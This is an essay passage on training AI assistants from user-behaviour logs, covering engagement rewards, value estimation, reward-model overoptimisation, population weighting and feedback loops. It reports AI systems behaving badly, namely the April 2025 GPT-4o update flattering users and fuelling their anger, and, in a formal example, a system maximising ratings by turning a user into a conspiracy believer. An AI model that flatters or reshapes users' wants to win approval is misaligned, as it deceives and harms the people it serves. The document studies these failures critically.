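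The reward model predicted hearts well for chatbots that weren't trained to earn them, but that didn't make it a safe target for training. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so this training would change conversations such as one about a quarrel. To fix the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would replace part of the weighted sum with a check on helpfulness.

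### Value as a hidden variable

A developer can treat value as something the log doesn't show and estimate how likely it is from everything the user did, instead of choosing a weight for each behavior. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) does this for Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. In the paper's model, each notification either has value for the user or doesn't. The log shows whether the user clicked, replied, lingered and so on, but not how these actions relate to value.

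The method therefore requires the developer to assume how one behavior, the anchor, relates to value. The researchers chose pressing the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification.

An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and we assume, as the researchers did, that half of them have value. Users press "See less often" on 50. All 50 must be among the 500 unwanted notifications, so users press the button on 10% of what they don't want. Users also reply to 200 notifications, and press the button on 4 of those. If those 4 are 10% of the unwanted notifications that got replies, then 40 were unwanted and the other 160 had value, so a notification that gets a reply has an 80% chance of having value. If users click on 400 notifications and press the button on 16 of them, the same calculation gives 160 unwanted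 ones and a 60% chance of value for a click.

This calculation wrongly makes clicking look like a bad sign, because people are more likely to press the button after they have clicked and seen the tweet. To correct for this, the researchers compared notifications chosen by an algorithm with others sent at random, and assumed that the random ones had no value for anyone. Suppose users in the example click on 16% of random notifications. They would then click on about 80 of the 500 unwanted ones, so the 16 presses after a click come from 80 notifications, a rate of 20%. The other 320 clicked notifications had value, which raises the figure for clicks to 80%. Since users have to click before they can reply, the same 20% rate applies to replies. The 4 presses after a reply therefore represent 20 unwanted notifications, and the figure for replies rises to 90%.

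The correction made a large difference to the real estimates:

| What the user did | Chance of value without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 25% | 77% |
| Lingered for more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

Without it, most of these actions would have lowered the chance of value below the 50% the researchers started from.

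The method assumes that the anchor carries information about value whatever else the user did, that no other behavior in the model depends on it, and that it means the same thing whatever the user did beforehand. Milli and colleagues explain that Twitter's "favorite" button would be a poor anchor because people also use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. "See less often" is better, though a user might press it on something she values but sees too often.

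Milli and colleagues designed their measure to differ from engagement, so they don't use engagement to evaluate it. They check whether its results make sense, for example whether a reply is stronger evidence than a click. This test is weak because if the results have to match the designers' expectations, they can't show that those expectations are wrong. Milli and colleagues revised the model after it gave results they didn't expect, although they had a good reason for the revision. They also describe stronger tests, such as asking people why they press a button, comparing the estimates with survey answers, and watching whether more users complain or leave once the system uses the measure.

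In the quarrel log, a developer could use the thumbs-down as an anchor. If people who disliked a reply were equally likely to press thumbs-down in both groups, the 30 presses for the questioning reply and 20 for the agreeing one would mean that 1.5 times as many people disliked the questioning reply. If the developer instead used a "no" in the survey a week later as the anchor, the 104 who rejected the agreeing reply and 68 who rejected the questioning one would mean that about 1.5 times as many people disliked the agreeing reply. With an anchor, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight, but the choice of anchor determines the result, as the choice of weight would.

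### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

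Adding a new reward can change which reply scores higher, even if the old reward keeps its full weight. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 1 and scores a questioning reply one point higher than an agreeing reply. If a reward based on thumbs ratings has a weight of 0.6 and scores the agreeing reply two points higher, the agreeing reply gains 1.2 points and wins by 0.2.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable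 results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over concerns about behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

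OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. The explanation is better evidence about how OpenAI checked the update. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings could be expected to do well on these tests, so they were a poor check on that reward. The testers' impressions were more independent, but OpenAI had no rule that let them stop a release.

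### Meta's character chatbots

Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role than raters' judgments in training chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chatbots. The main reward came from raters, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Other models predicted users' behavior, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The team relied mainly on raters because it could control the quality of their judgments, while data from users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

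The team found four biases in the models trained on users' behavior:

- **Delayed feedback:** People often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the model prefers long answers to questions.
- **Endings:** People tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattery and phrases such as "thank you" are common, so the model rewards those.
- **Uneven ratings:** The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict a rating from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
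- **Earlier turns:** The model relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed, instead of judging the latest reply.

The first bias could matter in the quarrel conversation. If an assistant began by asking what the woman's partner had said, the question might get no thumbs-up, even if it made the later draft much better.

Relying on raters didn't prevent every failure. On user traffic, Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long public test of version 12, engagement depth, which is how much people used the chatbots if they used them at all, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used them, barely changed (+0.05%).

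Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They also used predicted user behavior only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Later versions raised engagement again. One failure among eight public releases is weak evidence for an exact limit of 65%. Still, other developers could usefully check whether their reward model strongly favors a new version on one set of conversations but not on another, since that was the warning sign here.

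Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Engagement was Meta's stated goal, and the raters also judged which reply was more engaging, so these gains don't show whether users endorsed the time they spent with the chatbots. A developer who wants users to endorse that time can use Meta's precautions against overtraining, but would need to train for a different target.

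### Written standards

A written standard describes how the developer wants the assistant to behave, so it can cover situations where no user has reacted. The developer can use it to filter a log, instruct raters, score replies during training or test a model before release.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on Claude's intended character. It says Claude should not be sycophantic, or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is a kind the person "would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional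 support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources.

The constitution criticizes media and apps that serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to. It also warns against the opposite mistake of imposing a view of what is good for people. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and the constitution describes moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful.

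Under this standard, a developer couldn't count the woman's return two days later as a success in itself. The standard also rules out flattering her or lecturing her about how she treats her partner. But it doesn't determine which of the agreeing and questioning replies is better, since a friend might offer either, depending on what happened. The standard judges reliance by whether she would endorse it on reflection, so applying it still requires evidence of what people endorse, such as the answers they give a week later. Those answers have the defects of any survey, but the standard gives the developer a reason to collect them and to give them more weight than continuation rates.

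A written standard also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec didn't prevent the GPT-4o update, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution. A developer therefore needs to test each important part of the standard, including how the assistant behaves with people who keep returning for reassurance.

### Who chooses the standard

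The main objection to written standards is that they let developers choose the values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*'s online edition, argues that under Claude's constitution "Anthropic decides", although people in dozens of countries use Claude. It also argues that such a thorough document can appear to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. An article in Lawfare adds that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean.

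The objection is right about authority. Anthropic may have good reasons for discouraging unhealthy reliance, but that doesn't mean the public has consented. Publishing the document lets people criticize it but gives them no power to change it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to provide democratic involvement, though the details remain to be worked out.

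However, the objection also applies to a developer who drops the written standard and relies on the log. Someone at the company still decides whether conduct gets 50% or 60% of the weight, which behavior to use as an anchor, and what share of users must approve before a release. Each decision can determine whether the assistant agrees with the woman or questions her. These decisions are also harder for outsiders to challenge than a published sentence about flattery, because users never see them.

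Users' own answers can limit the developer's discretion but not remove it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A developer who relies on users' answers must therefore also decide whose answers count, and how much. A company that publishes its standard could also publish the weights, anchors and thresholds it uses to apply it. Critics could then point out that the quarrel log's result changes at a weight of 55%, and ask why the company chose a weight above or below that.

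## Moving from individual records to a population's values

A single assistant serves everyone in the log and affects many people who aren't in it, so a developer has to combine different people's values as well as weigh different kinds of evidence. The easiest way is to train on everyone's pooled records, but the system then learns what people commonly do, including things that most of them disapprove of.

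### What a system copies from a population

Suppose 90% of drivers roll slowly through a certain stop sign and 10% stop. In imitation learning, the system gives rolling a probability p. Its penalty is −log p whenever a recorded driver rolled and −log(1 − p) whenever one stopped, so the average penalty is:

−0.9 × log p − 0.1 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.9, so training pushes the system to match the proportions in its data. If it then picks actions at random with the probabilities it learned, it rolls through 90% of the time. If it always takes the most likely action, it rolls through every time, which makes it worse than the drivers it learned from.

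Taking the most likely action can also make a system better than the people it learns from. If every driver gets 5% of maneuvers wrong but they err in different places, the most common action is right everywhere. The system will still copy faults that most drivers share.

Rolling stops are a fault of this kind, at least in law. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, because it had learned from videos of people driving Teslas. At one stop sign, the car slowed down, crossed the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially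 trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

Tesla had once programmed a feature that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, according to *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the company released the feature to a limited group in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after meeting the national safety regulator. In version 12, nobody had programmed the rolling stops, and the engineers had to train them out.

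The 0.5% figure comes from a remark during a livestream, and Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first put it at 5%. The figure also depends on counting only a speed of exactly zero as a stop. We also cannot tell whether the car rolled that day because it had copied people or because of some other error.

Tesla had human labelers grade driving videos so that its system would learn only from people who had handled a situation well, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023). Musk told the labelers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do." This probably removed a lot of reckless driving. But if almost nobody stops completely at stop signs, the labelers had few full stops to choose from, and a passenger might well give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through.

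### Common conduct and approved conduct

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American nonprofit, surveys drivers every year about what they do and what they think of it. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, report answers from 2,699 people who had driven in the previous 30 days:

| Behavior | Did it in the past 30 days | Think people important to them would disapprove | Consider it very or extremely dangerous |
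|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 37% | 90% | 61% |
| Typing or sending a text or email | 28% | 94% | 93% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 28% | 95% | 78% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 20% | 98% | 95% |

These percentages give only a minimum for the share of people who did something they expected others to condemn. For speeding on freeways, 48% and 83% add up to 131%, so at least 31% of drivers must be in both groups.

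Drivers in the survey reported what they thought other people would think, which may differ from their own opinion. A question in an earlier edition came closer to measuring their own opinion. Claims Journal (2015) reports that 44% of drivers had gone at least 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, while 65% called this completely unacceptable. By the same arithmetic, between 9% and 44% had done something they themselves called completely unacceptable.

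Approval also depends on how much speeding a question describes. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions with 58 drivers and a survey of more than 16,000. Drivers generally thought speed limits were appropriate but often didn't think they had to follow them strictly, and many in the discussions accepted going about 10 mph over. The paper sorts drivers into five groups by attitude. The largest, at 26%, generally follows the limits but wants experienced drivers to have some discretion. Another 21% believe in strict compliance, and 16% think the driver should decide how fast to go, so an average of these attitudes would describe few drivers.

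People can also be wrong about what is common. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 47% said that other drivers in their neighborhood always or almost always come to a complete stop at stop signs. If Tesla's figure is even roughly right, these respondents were either badly mistaken or using "complete stop" loosely. A survey about stop signs could therefore accurately record what people approve of but be a poor guide to what they do.

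### The naturalistic fallacy

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that no amount of data about conduct can show how a machine ought to behave. Inferring what is right only from how things are is often called the naturalistic fallacy. In an earlier paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), they give the example of concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The inference is invalid whatever we think of dishonesty, because it draws a moral conclusion from a premise that makes no moral claim.

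A developer could repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people. The 2019 paper rejects this premise because most people cheat a little and some societies have practiced and condoned slavery. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also by Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, adds that the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to hold all the values they see in others.

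The developer could instead show the system only good conduct, as Tesla tried to do. In an example from the papers, a robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching orderly pedestrians, but might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. Kim and colleagues think that choosing the examples is reasonable, but that the standard then comes from the trainers, who should state and defend it.

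In their own proposal, Kim and colleagues test actions against ethical principles and use observation to supply the facts. One principle is that a person's reasons for acting must still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. A thief who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and he couldn't get away with it. Custom can help make an act acceptable, but only as a fact to which the principle applies. For example, a driver who pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap passes the test where drivers expect this and make room, because everyone already does it and traffic keeps moving.

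Two drivers can roll through a stop sign in the same way and get different results on the test. A driver who does it because the road is clear and everyone expects it may pass the test. A driver who does it because he counts on others to stop fails, since they wouldn't stop if they reasoned as he does. Video doesn't show which reason a driver had, so a system trained on it would need another source for that information.

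The logical point is sound, and it applies to surveys too, because "most drivers disapprove of speeding" is also a description. But conduct can still serve as evidence. A developer who openly aims to give people what they would endorse has supplied a moral premise, and can then use conduct and surveys to find out what people would endorse. The principles in *Taking Principles Seriously* also need a defense, which the paper leaves to other work.

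### When a few people produce most of the log

Pooling records also gives more influence to people who use a product more. In this invented log, 1,000 people choose between two styles of reply, A and B:

| | People | Conversations each | Chose A | Conversations in which A was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 45 | 80% | 3,600 of 4,500 |
| Light users | 900 | 5 | 40% | 1,800 of 4,500 |
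| Everyone | 1,000 | 9 on average | 60% of conversations | 5,400 of 9,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users produce half of the conversations in a log. They choose option A over option B 80% of the time, while the other 900 users choose A 40% of the time. A wins 60% of conversations, but if each person counts equally, its share is 44%, so B wins. A system trained on this log to take the most likely action would choose A for everyone.

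Developers can reduce this effect by limiting the number of conversations they use from each person. With a limit of 10, A's share would be 2,600 out of 5,500, or 47%. At 15, the two styles tie, and at any higher limit A has the larger share. As with the weights on different kinds of evidence, the data don't show where to set the limit.

Counting conversations makes sense if the developer wants to predict what the next user will choose, since that user is as likely to be a heavy user as a light one. It is harder to defend as a measure of what the population values. Heavy users have more at stake and know the product better, but some people use a product heavily because they have trouble stopping, and others use it lightly because it doesn't suit them. If the developer can tell the two groups apart, offering A to one and B to the other would avoid the choice.

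Weighting the records differently cannot add people who left none. Gabriel points out that principles can cover animals, the natural world and people not yet born, none of whom appear in the logs. The partner in the quarrel conversation is also missing from the logs, although the message will affect him as much as the woman who sends it.

### Products people use because others do

Even a log in which everyone counts equally can misrepresent a population if each person's choice depends on what the others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students. They call it a "product market trap" when many people use a product but would prefer that it didn't exist.

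The experiments used real incentives to find out how much students would need to be paid to give up a platform alone, and how much they would pay for everyone to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, put the sample at more than 1,000 students and the period without the platform at four weeks. A summary of the working paper gives these results:

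| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users offered for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who were worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$28 to her, and one where everyone except her uses it is worth −$87. She is therefore better off staying on TikTok while others use it, even though she would prefer that nobody could. Bursztyn and colleagues identify fear of missing out as a key reason for use.

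The exact shares are uncertain. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* cites a 2024 version of the paper in which 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off. The participants were also students, who may feel more pressure than most people to use the platforms their friends use. On the summary's figures, about a third of TikTok users were not worse off and would lose something if the platform disappeared.

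None of the methods for discounting choices would detect such a trap, because the students use the platforms consistently, understand what they are choosing and may have perfect self-control. A survey asking each student whether she was glad she had used TikTok last week could also miss it, since she may well be glad she wasn't left out.

An AI assistant could create a similar trap. Suppose job applicants use one to write long, polished cover letters because everyone else does, though all of them would prefer that nobody did. The log would contain thousands of letters that applicants copied and messages thanking the assistant. To discover the problem, the developer would have to ask applicants about a change that affects everyone, such as having the assistant keep all cover letters to one page.

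### Asking a population directly

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in many countries to rank possible replies to sensitive prompts and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings largely matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of the document in response to some of the disagreements.

This gave people outside the company some influence over the standard, but OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements to act on. The sample is also small for a product used worldwide. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but if 50 of them live in one country, the margin for that country is about 14 points.

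A majority can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues note that in 1838 a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. The men who lost this right had no say in the decision. A larger survey wouldn't solve this problem, which is one reason to ask people why they hold a view as well as count how many hold it.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman) proposes a method for combining individuals' values, called a moral graph. A chatbot interviews each participant about a prompt, such as a request for advice about an abortion. It asks what the participant would want an assistant to pay attention to in its reply, and turns the answers into a short description of a value. Participants then read about someone who shifts from relying on one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each yes adds an arrow from the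 first value to the second. The values that people most often consider wiser in that situation become the target for training.

A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive prompts. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had decided in advance to weight their values more heavily.

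This is a promising answer to the weighting problem because influence comes from other participants' judgment, not from how often someone uses a product. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and its wording may have made some values sound wiser than others. The study also collected and reconciled values without training a model on them. Participants never saw the replies their graph would produce, so feeling represented by the process doesn't show that they would endorse those replies.

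### Norms in place of summed preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than try to satisfy the combined preferences of a population. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. People can want very different things from life and still agree on how an assistant should treat them.

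Adding up preferences can give a different result from a standard that people have to agree on. Suppose 10,000 drivers each save three seconds by rolling through a stop sign, and one pedestrian is injured as a result. The first approach favors rolling if 30,000 saved seconds are worth more than the injury, so the result depends on how seconds are weighed against injuries. Under the second, the drivers would have to offer the pedestrian a reason to accept the practice, and many small savings of time may not be one.

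Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because it thinks free speech helps people find the truth, and another ranks it below because it thinks some speech threatens people's safety. The groups can argue about these reasons, but the rankings alone make their disagreement look like a difference in taste. Rankings also make the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it look arbitrary, because they don't record why people came to think slavery was wrong.

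Written principles contain more of this reasoning, but Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too loose. Vague principles can fail in new situations, and developers have to keep patching them. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which would represent how values support each other and distinguish values from passing wishes and addictions. It counts ideas behind the moral graph among the early examples but acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical.

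The case for agreed norms is strongest where one person's choice affects others, as in traffic or in a quarrel that only one side reports. People who disagree about whether an assistant should comfort or challenge them might still agree that it shouldn't present one person's account of another as fact. The other person in the quarrel could accept that norm too. But millions of people can't negotiate, so somebody has to judge what they would accept. Gabriel asks who has the right to select the principles, and replacing preferences with norms doesn't answer that.

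### Practical knowledge in what people do

One reply to all these proposals is that people know more about how to act than they can say, and their behavior reflects this knowledge. People surveyed about stop signs would probably recommend a full stop at the line. They might not mention that drivers then creep forward to see past a parked van, or that they make eye contact with someone waiting to cross.

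Tesla's experience gives the reply some support. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach* describes a demonstration in which the system, trained on human driving, steered around trash bins, fallen cones and debris, even where this meant breaking some traffic rules. Writing a rule for every such obstacle would be hard, and collecting the rules by survey would be harder.

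But a common practice can also be a bad habit that people justify to themselves. In the survey by Steinbach and colleagues, 49% of drivers agreed that keeping up with traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit. They may have learned this from experience, but the researchers list the claim that speeding is safer among the ways drivers justify it to themselves. More videos of speeding or interviews with speeders wouldn't settle whether the drivers are right. Crash records could help if researchers compared drivers on similar roads who kept to the limit with those who kept up with traffic.

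An assistant can similarly learn from a log how people word an apology so that it sounds sincere, which few of them could explain in a survey. The log is a much weaker guide to whether the assistant should take the woman's side against her partner, because it shows only that people in her position like having the assistant on their side. To find out whether people could accept this practice, a developer would also have to ask people who have received such messages.

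## Checking whether the system shaped the behavior it learns from

People in the quarrel log may like having the assistant on their side partly because earlier versions took their side. People adapt to what an assistant shows them, and the developer trains the next version on their responses. After a few rounds, the log partly records the assistant's own effects on people.

Companies already run such loops. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that, once fully deployed, learned from users' reactions to its own recommendations. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. The report argues that users' reactions are harder to game than a reward model because they directly reflect users' real preferences, but they do so only if the recommender hasn't altered how users react.

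A system can shape the behavior it learns from by limiting people's options, changing what they want, or leading them to act differently because they know it is learning from them.

### Fewer options in each version

Limited options can distort a log even if what users want doesn't change. Suppose users consistently approve of 60% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that question them. The first version of an assistant gives equal numbers of each, and the developer trains each new version to imitate the replies that users approved of in the last one. About 55% of the first version's approved replies agree with the user (60 ÷ (60 + 50)), so the second version agrees about 55% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 1.2, and after ten rounds the assistant agrees 86% of the time.

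A developer who looked only at the approved replies would conclude that users overwhelmingly want agreement. The approval rates would still be 60% and 50%, but the developer can measure them only while the assistant gives enough questioning replies to typical users.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a similar loop entrenches beliefs. Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn from people whose beliefs they have reinforced. The paper reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for, so comparing diversity before and after a release can't show that the loop caused the drops.

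### Users who steer the system

People also change their behavior to influence what they will see later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player actually picked every song at random, so any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from what people believed.

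Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. Separately, the researchers told half of all participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. That half rated about 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped about three more within the first five seconds.

Participants who had heard about listening time rated three fewer songs than those who had heard nothing. Their instructions didn't mention ratings, so they weren't just doing what they were told. But if people were trying to steer their recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who were going to get recommendations, and Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. The experiment also counted ratings without checking whether they were sincere. Someone who uses the like button more because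 she thinks it affects her recommendations may be reporting her taste more fully.

The survey afterward gives better evidence of misleading ratings. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they avoided liking things they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of them. About 47% said they steered algorithms in daily life, though this figure comes from ChatGPT's sorting of the answers, which varied considerably.

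A chatbot user who knows that her ratings train the assistant might similarly give a useful reply a thumbs-down because she wants shorter replies in future. A developer who takes the rating as her judgment of that reply will wrongly conclude that she didn't find it useful. Comparisons between versions can mislead in the same way. Cen and colleagues point out that people may press "like" more often under a new algorithm because they are trying to correct it.

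### When use changes what people want

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute conversation. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had first chosen.

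Some of this change is probably learning. People found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and those who had wanted a human and got one found them less supportive than expected. These are sensible reasons to change one's mind, so a developer shouldn't treat every change after use as manipulation. The human partners were also strangers, and participants answered right after the conversation. But Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Preferences moved toward AI and away from humans when the conversations turned personal.

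Repeated use can also make how much people want something diverge from how much they like it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and inclined to build a bond. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks.

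In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who used the relationship-seeking versions became sadder about conversations ending, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Over the month, about 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less.

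A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant after a month. One who trained on return visits might mistake growing attachment for growing satisfaction. The effects were modest, and people preferred moderate warmth to either extreme, so the results don't count against friendliness in general.

### Judging by earlier or later wants

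If an assistant can change what people want, the developer has to decide which wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem formally. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgments. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. The paper calls a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

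In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on he rates them at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them breaks even after two rounds of showing him the theories, so over three or more rounds it does best by turning him into a believer.

The next example is invented and has only two periods. The woman in the quarrel conversation uses an assistant on Monday and Tuesday, and it treats her the same way both evenings. How it treats her on Monday affects what she wants on Tuesday:

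| What the assistant does | Worth per evening, by Monday's wants | Worth per evening, by Tuesday's wants | Total by earlier wants | Total by later wants | Total by wants at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions her account | 5 | 5 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Sympathizes, then questions gently | 3 | 8 | 6 | 16 | **11** |
| Takes her side | 0 | 9 | 0 | **18** | 9 |

The earlier total judges both evenings by what she wants on Monday, and the later total judges both by what she wants on Tuesday. The last column judges each evening by what she wants that evening. The best way to treat her is different under each standard.

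If the assistant is judged by her earlier wants, it may do only what serves those wants. This prevents it from flattering her until she likes it. But if she had wanted flattery on Monday, the assistant would have to keep flattering her after she changed her mind, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". The standard also doesn't prevent all unwelcome influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

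Judging a system's influence by what the user wants afterward permits any influence that leaves her satisfied, however much she would have objected beforehand. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

A standard that judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment permits influence if the later gains outweigh the earlier dislike. The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over five evenings, taking her side would be worth 36 and sympathizing 35. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time effectively use this standard. Planning less far ahead isn't always safer, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust only later.

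Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find none that works in every case. The most cautious one allows a system to act only if the result scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard.

We also can't tell from the numbers which wants deserve priority. Someone who dreads exercise, takes it up and comes to love it could have the same ratings as Bob, but most people would judge the influence in that case differently. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about goals, the developer has to supply a judgment that the data don't contain.

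### Estimating the shift before release

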